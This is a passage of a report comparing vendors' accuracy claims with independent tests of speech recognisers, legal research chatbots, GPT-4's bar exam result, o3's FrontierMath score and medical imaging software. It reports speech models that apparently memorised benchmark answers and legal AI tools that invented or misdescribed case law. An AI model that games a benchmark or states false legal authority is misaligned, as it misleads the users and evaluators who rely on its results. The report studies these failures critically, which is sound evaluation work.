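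McGuire used the match error rate, which is never higher than the WER because it also counts added words in the denominator.

Beck and colleagues' recordings give the cleanest measurement. They were new, so no developer could have trained on them, and 85 annotators transcribed them from scratch. AppTek, the speech-technology company that commissioned the recordings, did not enter a recogniser of its own. But the results do not directly show how accurate paid services are.

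*Beyond WER* has the weakest references of the five, because its scores mostly measure agreement with Gemini. A correctly transcribed word counts as an error if Gemini got it wrong. The authors work for Stimuler, a language-learning company, and their own model had the lowest WER in all three regions. They had trained it on transcripts generated by Gemini, so it could have learned Gemini's transcription patterns as well as the speakers' accents.

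Their results also show that WER can obscure errors in names. AssemblyAI's Universal-3-Pro had a WER of 7.2% for the Indian speakers but missed or misspelled 21% of the names they mentioned. Names make up a small share of all words, so these errors barely affect WER, but a user searching the transcript for a person or company would notice them immediately.

Accent still makes a large difference, including among native speakers. Across the twelve models that Beck and colleagues tested, the average WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 14.1% for Scottish speakers and 14.8% for Singaporeans. In tests by Ayllon and colleagues, the ten best systems had error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English and 6.6% to 13.0% on varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English. Their accent test has only ten clips for each of 23 accents, about an hour in all, so small differences between products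 are unreliable.

Error rates also varied with the type of background noise. The ten best systems had a WER of at most 4.0% when music was playing, but 12.5% to 19.5% with noise such as traffic or a crowd. The authors suggest that chatter is harder to filter out because it is itself speech. All ten systems' WERs were three to five points higher for excited or laughing speakers than for angry or frightened ones.

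Error rates varied most for speakers with speech impairments. Alsayegh and Masood found error rates of 0.9% to 7.6% for mild dysarthria, 18% to 32% for moderate and 52% to 69% for severe. The mild group had only two people, and the tests date from September 2025. Even so, the same service could be nearly perfect for a customer with mild dysarthria and too inaccurate to use for one with severe dysarthria.

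Some vendors sell medical versions of their recognisers. Deepgram's Nova-3 Medical did slightly worse than the ordinary Nova-3 on speech with moderate dysarthria, with an error rate of 23.8% against 21.8%, though the recordings did not test medical vocabulary. In *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study of conversations between nurses and patients at home that did test it, Amazon's medical service got 46% of medical names wrong, compared with 61% for its general service, but the general service was more accurate overall. A medical version may therefore be better at recognising medical terms but no better at recognising patients' speech in general.

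Every system in the study did poorly on those home visits. Amazon's general service was the most accurate, with an average WER of 59% and a median of 39%. Some of its errors came from crediting words to the wrong speaker when people talked quickly or over each other, which the scoring penalized even if the words were right.

### Leaderboards and current accuracy

Buyers can also compare systems on public leaderboards, which rank them by word error rate (WER) on standard recordings. The AI company Hugging Face runs the most widely used one, the Open ASR Leaderboard. Its rankings are more independent than a vendor's own announcement, but developers can download many of the test recordings and their correct transcripts, so they could tune their systems to the test.

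Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 models from the leaderboard for signs that developers had fitted them to these answers. They used VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. Some of its reference transcripts are wrong, and several models reproduced the mistakes instead of what the speaker said. The researchers silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether models would write them anyway. They also had a synthetic voice read the correct words. Models that had repeated a faulty reference for the original recording mostly transcribed the synthetic voice correctly, which suggests that they had memorised the recording.

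Most of the 11 models, including several near the top of the leaderboard, showed signs of this fitting on at least one check. The researchers work for Hume AI, a voice-technology company that is promoting its own benchmark with private recordings, so they had a reason to find fault with public benchmarks. But without such fitting, it is hard to explain why a model would write down a word missing from the audio. Hugging Face has since added hidden test sets.

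No Hume product was among the systems tested on Hume's private recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average WER, 6.7%. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which anyone can download, averaged 7.4% and had the lowest WER on conversation, 6.5%. Google's current model, Chirp 3, had a WER of 7.1% on conversation, higher than the 4.9% Google announced in 2017 for different recordings. Half of the systems had WERs above 9.6% on conversation, and the worst reached 31.5%.

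An error rate of about 5% is now realistic for the better products when a native speaker talks clearly, and for some learners of English reading aloud. That figure is too optimistic for speech recorded in street noise, many regional and second-language accents, or moderate speech impairment.

There is less evidence for claims of human-level accuracy. McGuire describes the best results on non-native speakers reading aloud as approaching human level, but takes the human error rate of about 5.8% from earlier studies of other recordings. None of these 2025 and 2026 tests had people transcribe the same material as the software. A stranger might also mishear much of what someone with severe dysarthria or a caller on a noisy street says, so a high error rate on such recordings does not prove that the software is worse than a person.

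## Language-model products: published scores re-run by outsiders

Unlike speech recognition, products built on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly lack a standard way to count errors. They write free text, so somebody has to judge whether an answer is right. Companies can therefore choose what to call an error, whom to compare the product with and how much computing to use on each question. These choices account for much of the gap between companies' and outsiders' results in three disputes, over legal research tools, GPT-4's bar exam result and a mathematics score for OpenAI's o3.

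### Legal research tools

Language models sometimes state things that are false or cite sources that don't exist, which the industry calls hallucination. US courts have reprimanded lawyers for filing briefs with cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal research tools said they had dealt with the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

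These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. They search a database of cases, statutes or articles, and a language model writes an answer from the documents they find. The search may return cases that share words with the question but concern a different rule, and even when the search returns the right case, the model may misread it.

The companies published no test results to support their claims, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the tools themselves. The team, mostly from Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varied by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them in a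 sample of 48.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no source for a correct statement.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

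GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools, so retrieval probably helped. With 202 questions, chance could move these rates by five to seven points either way, too little to explain the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because many of its answers were incomplete. Counting only complete answers, it hallucinated in about 45%, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

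Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally likely in every word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' rates. The tools also tended to fail in different ways. Faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, while a poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

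### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides and templates, but not Westlaw's tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported Thomson Reuters's objection that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for this kind of legal research. The objection was fair, but the company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It granted access after the study came out, and the researchers put the same questions to the tool in late May. Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

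LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, and that its own analysis suggested a much lower rate. Its promise covered only "linked" citations, which users can click to open the source. The study does not refute this narrow claim. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he too was talking about made-up cases and statutes. The study's headline rates count invented sources together with real ones that the tools misdescribed.

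The wider definition is more useful to a lawyer, who can catch an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should check each important legal claim against the authority offered for it, including whether that authority applies in the relevant place and on the relevant date.

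Thomson Reuters also replied that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never saw from customers. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, and two lawyers had graded each answer. Its reply included neither the questions nor the grades, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The mix of questions may still explain part of the gap, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their test hard and did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. But questions with false assumptions were not the cause, since the tools were most accurate on those, and hallucination rates remained high on general legal research.

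### Later tests of legal tools

The 17% to 33% range describes products from early 2024. LexisNexis said an April 2024 upgrade had fixed many of the problems. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates two newer assistants, Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel.

Both companies now also sell tools that survey the law of all 50 states at once. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and scored the answers against a survey by US Department of Labor lawyers. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. The Westlaw tool found 91% of the provisions in the survey and the Lexis tool found 29%, but half of the Westlaw tool's "yes" answers were wrong.

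The comparison put both commercial products at a disadvantage. The researchers, also from Stanford, had helped build a competing tool, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes, many turned out to be omissions by the government lawyers, and correcting these raised its score to 92%. They did not do the same for the commercial tools, though this could add at most about nine points to Westlaw's score, which would still leave it at 67%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools.

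Unlike the results above, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of legal research from October 2025, includes a human baseline. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Four AI products scored 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Accuracy made up half of the score, citations 40% and presentation 10%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answers.

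ChatGPT, one of the four, scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average of the three specialist products. The specialists scored six points higher on citations.

Vals AI, a benchmarking company, had a customer relationship with at least one participant and let vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing. The test is therefore good evidence that some AI products can match lawyers on such questions, but it does not cover the two companies whose claims started the dispute. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that outside evaluations of legal AI are slow to appear and that each is a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks.

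### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), two legal scholars had run the exam with Casetext, whose CoCounsel assistant used GPT-4. Casetext therefore had a commercial interest in a good result.

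The Uniform Bar Exam has a maximum of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4's reported score was 298, with 158 from multiple choice and 140 from the essays. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so a score of 298 can fall at very different percentiles depending on the comparison group.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4. OpenAI cited no source, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The figure matches a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez compared four groups.

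| Exam score | February takers | July takers | First-time takers | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 73rd percentile | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 320 | 98th | 90th | 82nd | 74th |

GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 put it at about the 68th percentile of July test takers, the 62nd of first-time takers and the 45th of those who passed. It would have needed about 320 to reach the top 10% of July takers.

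The figure for those who passed follows from the one for first-time takers. With F(s) as the share of first-time takers who score below s, and 270 as the most common pass mark:

percentile among those who passed = (F(298) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270))

About 62% of first-time bar exam takers score below GPT-4's 298, and 31% score below a passing score of 270. Among the 69% who pass, about 45% score below GPT-4 (31 of every 69). Martínez reports the 48th percentile in his abstract, but in his table that percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

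The figure for July takers comes from a published Illinois chart. The other two are less certain, because Martínez had to estimate how first-time takers' scores are distributed. He assumed a bell curve around their average of about 288 points and worked out its width from New York's pass rate.

"Test takers" most naturally means the July group, since February's candidates are mostly people who failed before. If the claim is that the model matches lawyers, it should be compared with those who passed. Either way, OpenAI called its percentiles conservative, but they were not for this exam, because the model looked better against February takers than against any of the other three groups. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

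Martínez also checked the score itself by running the multiple-choice half 50 times. GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right on average, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable. The original researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official marking guidelines or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from successful candidates in Maryland, but nobody knows what marks those answers received.

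Even so, the claim that GPT-4 passed is fairly safe. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed 112 from the essays to reach 270, a mark that about 96% of first-time takers exceed. GPT-4 would fail only if its essays were worth 28 points less than the researchers gave them.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Both sides in the bar exam dispute agreed on the multiple-choice score, but the reported scores differed on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

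Epoch AI suggested several possible reasons, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) or given the model more computing power for each question. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change of problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A version of o3 that solved a quarter of the 180 problems in the earlier set would have solved about 45. If the later set consisted of those 180 problems plus 110 new ones, that version would still have scored more than 15%, even if it failed every new one.

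The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version "is a different model" tuned for use in chat and other products, and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's later measurement and was close to what customers got, but OpenAI used the higher score in its headline.

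OpenAI's role in the benchmark made the gap look worse. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only on the day the company announced o3's score. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all except a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying.

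OpenAI's access to the solutions does not show that it trained o3 on them. If it had done so heavily, the released model would probably have solved more than a tenth of the problems, although that was not the same model as the one announced. Still, OpenAI had announced a record on a test it owned, using problems whose answers it held, and readers in December did not know this. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now mentions the funding and the access alongside the scores.

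The dispute has no bearing on what AI can do now. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### Laboratory scores in 2026

Outsiders now struggle even to repeat a company's test. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. In the published scores for agentic coding (multi-step programming work done by a model), Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted that this ranking reflected the models' real abilities, because the companies had disclosed very little about their prompts, tools and scoring methods.

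The older cases show no typical difference between a laboratory's score and an outsider's. Martínez's multiple-choice result was within 0.1 percentage points of the original, while Epoch AI's result was about 15 points below OpenAI's headline score. Martínez could copy the original prompts and settings. When he changed only the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 70.9% with a bare instruction to 79.5% with worked examples, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time takers on the multiple-choice half of the exam. Two parties can therefore test the same model on the same questions, report their results honestly, and still differ by eight or nine points.

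## Medical imaging: commercial products compared on stored scans

Testing software that reads medical scans involves fewer choices than testing a chatbot, because testers don't have to write prompts and vendors usually fix the settings before sale. The software's measured accuracy therefore depends mostly on whose scans the testers use and how they decide which patients were ill.

Two research papers helped spread the idea that software could read scans as well as specialists. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google presented a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* recounts that they trained it on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by ophthalmologists. On two other sets of photographs, its sensitivity was above 96% and its specificity above 93%, which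 approached or exceeded the performance of individual ophthalmologists. The program was scored against the majority opinion of a panel of ophthalmologists, so a high score meant that it agreed with specialists as a group.

A year later, researchers at Stanford University described CheXNet, a program that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays, in a paper with "radiologist-level" in its title. They compared it with four radiologists on 420 X-rays. They used the radiologists' own labels as the reference standard, so they didn't check the program's or the radiologists' readings against what was actually wrong with the patients. CheXNet was also an academic project, not a product hospitals could buy.

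Hospitals can now buy hundreds of products that read scans, and several research groups have tested them side by side.

### How the comparisons work

Researchers usually collect every suitable scan that a clinic made over some period, so that no one can pick the easy ones, and run several vendors' products on the whole set. Because the scans are old, hospital records or a cancer registry can show which patients turned out to have cancer. Retinal disease seldom leaves such a clear record, so researchers studying it rely on careful human grading.

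A company's own test tends to give a higher score than an independent one, even if the company runs it honestly. Its test collection may contain many advanced tumours and perfectly healthy lungs but few of the harder cases in between, or it may contain only good images. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's 2016 paper among several studies that processed the retinal photographs or removed the poorer ones. Similarly, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* explains that lung-screening collections mostly hold thin-slice CT scans made to one standard, while everyday hospital scans often have thicker slices, varying radiation doses and signs of other diseases.

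Most products score each scan and flag those above a cut-off, so measured accuracy also depends on how the cut-off is chosen. A company that chooses it on scans from the same hospitals as its test scans will get close to the best possible balance between missed patients and false alarms. At another hospital, a different camera or an older population may raise all the scores, and the product will then flag many healthy patients. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, notes that specificity often drops the most when software moves to outside data.

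Researchers can also measure accuracy without a cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a product gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A product can have a high AUC and still do badly in a clinic if its cut-off is too high or too low.

Some companies test their products on large sets of cases that were not hand-picked. Eyenuk staff tested an earlier version of the company's retinal product, EyeArt, on photographs from 101,710 consecutive patient visits to 404 clinics (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*).

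### Seven retinal products on US veterans' photographs

Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies to submit retinal software. Five companies submitted a total of seven algorithms, on the condition that the researchers would not reveal which result belonged to which company. Every algorithm was already in clinical use somewhere or had a regulator's approval, and one had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The companies could find out in advance which camera and image format the hospitals used and adjust their software. Each then sent a computer with a finished version installed, and the software ran without an internet connection. Public grants and a medical charity paid for the research.

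The test used 311,604 photographs from 34,901 screening visits by 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. No participating company had trained or tested its software on these photographs. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the grades that US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) staff had given at the time.

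These figures are much lower than Google's 96%, but they measure something different. The VA refers patients with any retinopathy or with unreadable photographs. The VA's graders put 8,465 visits in this group.

| VA grade at the visit | Visits | Share of the 8,465 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable photographs | 3,861 | 46% |
| Mild retinopathy | 3,321 | 39% |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 1,283 | 15% |

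If an algorithm correctly found no disease in a photograph that the human grader could not read, the scoring counted it as a miss. Many health services also refer patients only once the disease reaches the moderate stage. A sensitivity of 51% therefore doesn't mean that the software missed half of the patients who needed treatment.

A smaller comparison gives a better idea of the algorithms' quality. An ophthalmologist and two retina specialists regraded 735 visits without seeing the original grades, and another specialist settled their disagreements. Against this stricter reference standard, the VA's graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only algorithm G showed no statistically significant difference from them on either measure, at 80.5% and 81.3%. Two others had higher sensitivity (92.7%) but raised more false alarms. Algorithm A raised fewer false alarms than the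 graders but missed more patients with the disease.

The VA graders missed no readable case of moderate or worse retinopathy in this sample. Three algorithms did about as well, while A, B and C did significantly worse. Algorithm A found only 74.4% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. That corresponds to 11 missed cases out of 43. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 85%, but even 85% would be poor for a disease that can cause severe vision loss.

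The hospitals' procedures also affected the results. Atlanta's staff routinely dilated patients' pupils and retook bad photographs. Unreadable photographs came from 2.5% of visits there, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, where staff did not routinely use dilating drops. The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta, although the two cities' patients also differed in race and in how many had retinopathy.

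UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*, a press release from the lead researcher's university, says the algorithms "don't perform as well as they claim". This goes further than the published data. The results are anonymous, so readers can't compare any company's claim with its product's score, and the companies' published figures often use a different definition of disease. The study is, however, strong evidence that products sold for the same job differed greatly in performance and that most did worse than the people already doing it.

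### Eight named products in London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in London and names the companies. Eight of the 25 companies invited took part. Their software processed about 1.2 million photographs from every screening visit in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, and 201,438 visits had complete human grades. The National Health Service (NHS) and two charities paid for the work, and no company saw the human grades.

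In the English screening programme, up to three people grade each patient's photographs, and the final grade was the reference standard. "Referable" disease means moderate or worse retinopathy, or damage to the macula, the centre of the retina.

| Product | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative retinopathy flagged | People without referable disease flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
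| EyeArt 3.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% |

EyeArt is the clearest case of a published claim that held. It had a sensitivity of 95.5% in the trial behind its FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, and a later version scored slightly higher in London. But it also flagged two in five people who did not need a referral. About half of those people had mild retinopathy. The rest had no retinopathy that graders could see, and EyeArt flagged a quarter of everyone in that group.

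The same check is impossible for LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which in 2018 became the first such product to win FDA clearance. In its trial of 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Its maker and Google were both invited to the American and London comparisons, but neither company took part in either.

Products did much better in the London study than in the VA study, but the two studies agree more than their headline ranges suggest. The London products also varied widely on mild retinopathy, flagging between 44% and 97% of mild cases with a healthy macula, but differed far less on serious disease. The main disagreement is over proliferative retinopathy, on which no London product did nearly as badly as algorithm A in the VA study. Eyenuk, Retmarker and OphtAI took part in both studies, but their software had changed in between, and algorithm A may have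 come from one of the other two companies in the VA study.

Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that all eight products did as well as or better than the human graders who look at the photographs first, at least for moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy. Those graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as needing a referral. But the software flags a case if it detects any retinopathy or can't read the photograph, which is a lower threshold than needing a referral. The graders noted at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of the same cases. Measured against that figure, three products did better than the graders and five did worse.

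The study's reference standard also favours the human graders, because senior staff recheck every photograph in which the first grader sees disease but only a tenth of those the first grader clears. If the first grader wrongly clears a patient, the mistake usually becomes part of the standard. Given both problems, "about as good as a first-line grader on serious disease" is a fair description of these products.

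The researchers wanted software that would clear the healthy majority and leave everyone else to human graders, so false alarms matter less here than the table might suggest. Used this way, MONA would remove 77% of visits from the graders' queue and NEC only 26%. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 patients whom the programme had referred urgently for retinopathy.

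A service using the software alone would need a stricter standard. The programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At the settings in the table, only Remidio met both standards. Six of the eight products also had a second setting that raised fewer alarms and caught fewer referable cases.

### Seven lung-cancer products on chest X-rays

Lung cancer allows a firmer reference standard, because hospital records eventually show which patients had it. In 2026 Maiter, Taylor and colleagues published a comparison of seven products in *Radiology*. According to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* on HealthManagement.org, they used 5,235 consecutive chest X-rays, one per patient, from adults referred to one hospital trust in Sheffield, England, between July 2020 and February 2021. Family doctors and other primary-care staff had referred them for any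 reason, not just suspected cancer.

The trust's lung-cancer team had confirmed the disease in 1.6% of these patients by August 2021. Excluding tumours that were invisible on the X-ray even in hindsight lowered the figure to 1.4%, or 72 patients. This exclusion is reasonable for testing software that has only the image to work with, but it makes X-rays look better at finding cancer than they are. The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a comparison of two other commercial tools, reported that only 55% of the abnormalities radiologists confirmed on CT scans were visible on the matching chest X-rays.

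The seven makers were Annalise.ai, Gleamer, Infervision, Milvue, Oxipit, Qure.ai and Rayscape. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that all their products carried the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, and that one had FDA clearance.

| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' original reports |
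|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% (15 of 72 cancers) | 77.8% (56 of 72) | 59.7% (43 of 72) |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Flagged patients who had a visible cancer | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |
| AUC (six products) | 0.80 | 0.94 | – |

Each row gives the extremes for that measure, so the figures in a column don't all come from the same product. The 37% for radiologists is calculated from their other published figures.

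Three products found more of the cancers than the radiologists had, and four found fewer. With only 72 cancers, chance could easily move a product's sensitivity by ten points in either direction, so a product slightly ahead of the radiologists may not be better. But chance can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 21% and 78%.

The radiologists were a strong comparison group, since the same seven chest specialists had written 91% of the reports. Their sensitivity may also understate how many patients they would have helped, because it counts only the 2.2% of reports that identified a tumour, while 2.8% raised a suspicion of cancer. A radiologist who wrote that a shadow needed another look could have sent the patient for the right test, but that report would not have counted as detecting a tumour.

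All seven products raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. The smallest excess was 10 and the largest was 2,039, or nearly two for every five patients. Typically, the software had labelled some other abnormality as a tumour. The researchers estimated that if every extra alarm led to a CT scan, the added cost for these patients would range from £1,200 to £244,000, depending on the product.

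The products also disagreed about which patients to flag. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means the products agreed only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed. Two hospitals using different products would therefore often get different answers about the same X-ray.

Different cut-offs probably explain much of the spread in sensitivity. The AUCs, from 0.80 to 0.94, are closer together than the sensitivities, so several products seem to rank patients in broadly similar ways but use different cut-offs. Cut-offs don't explain all of the spread, because AUC also differed significantly in nine of the 15 pairs of products that supplied scores. A hospital can't always correct a badly placed cut-off, since one of the seven products gave no continuous score.

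Some of the same companies had done much better in an earlier comparison. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance* (2024), part of a Dutch-led effort called Project AIR, tested seven products for spotting lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancerous. The test had 386 patients and 17 human readers, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection*. The readers averaged an AUC of 0.81. Annalise.ai's product scored 0.90, Lunit's 0.93, Milvue's 0.86 and Oxipit's 0.88, according to HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays*.

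In Project AIR, 144 of the 386 patients (37%) had a nodule, while in Sheffield 1.4% had a visible cancer. The AUCs in the two studies overlap, so the software may have worked about equally well in both. But Project AIR's AUCs don't measure how many false alarms a product would raise among thousands of ordinary patients, and false alarms were the products' main weakness in Sheffield. Louis Plesner, a Danish radiologist who led another comparison on chest X-rays, reached a conclusion closer to Sheffield's. He said in Imaging Technology News' *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* that radiologists "generally outperform AI in real-life scenarios" with a wide variety of patients.

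Qure.ai's chest X-ray product, qXR, was the one with FDA clearance. In April 2026 its chief medical officer said that building such software into routine work in the US would "substantially reduce missed diagnoses" (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The Sheffield results neither support nor contradict this. According to RT Medical, the researchers published the results without naming the products, so qXR could be the one that found 56 of the 72 cancers or the one that found 15. They also tested the software alone, whereas the company's claim was about software that assists a radiologist.

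England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on what to buy, is more cautious. It lists 13 products for analysing chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer, including at least one from each of the seven makers, and recommends more research on all of them.

### Fractures and mammograms

Luiken and colleagues in Munich tested three fracture detectors on X-rays of 1,037 adults, about 30% of whom had a fracture. Morton gives the results for each detector by name in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*.

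| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rayvolve (AZmed) | 79.5% | 90.3% |
| BoneView (Gleamer) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| RBfracture (Radiobotics) | 60.9% | 93.6% |

RBfracture missed nearly twice as many fractures as Rayvolve and raised about a third fewer false alarms. All three products' AUCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.73 in patients with several fractures. BoneView's AUC for dislocations was 0.55, close to chance. The reference standard was the verified radiology report, or a CT scan if one had settled the question. Because most patients' results were judged against radiologists' own reports, the study can't show whether the software would have beaten the radiologists.

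For breast cancer, Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one FDA-cleared product on 31,517 examinations from 2010 to 2019. They used a state cancer registry to identify which women were diagnosed within a year. Because the product sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, the researchers scored it twice. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives these figures for the 26,693 ordinary digital mammograms.

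| Reader | Sensitivity | Women recalled for more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| Software, recalling elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| Software, recalling intermediate and elevated risk | 94.0% | 41.8% |

With the first rule, the software missed more cancers than the radiologists and recalled twice as many women. With the second, it missed fewer cancers but recalled nearly six times as many women.

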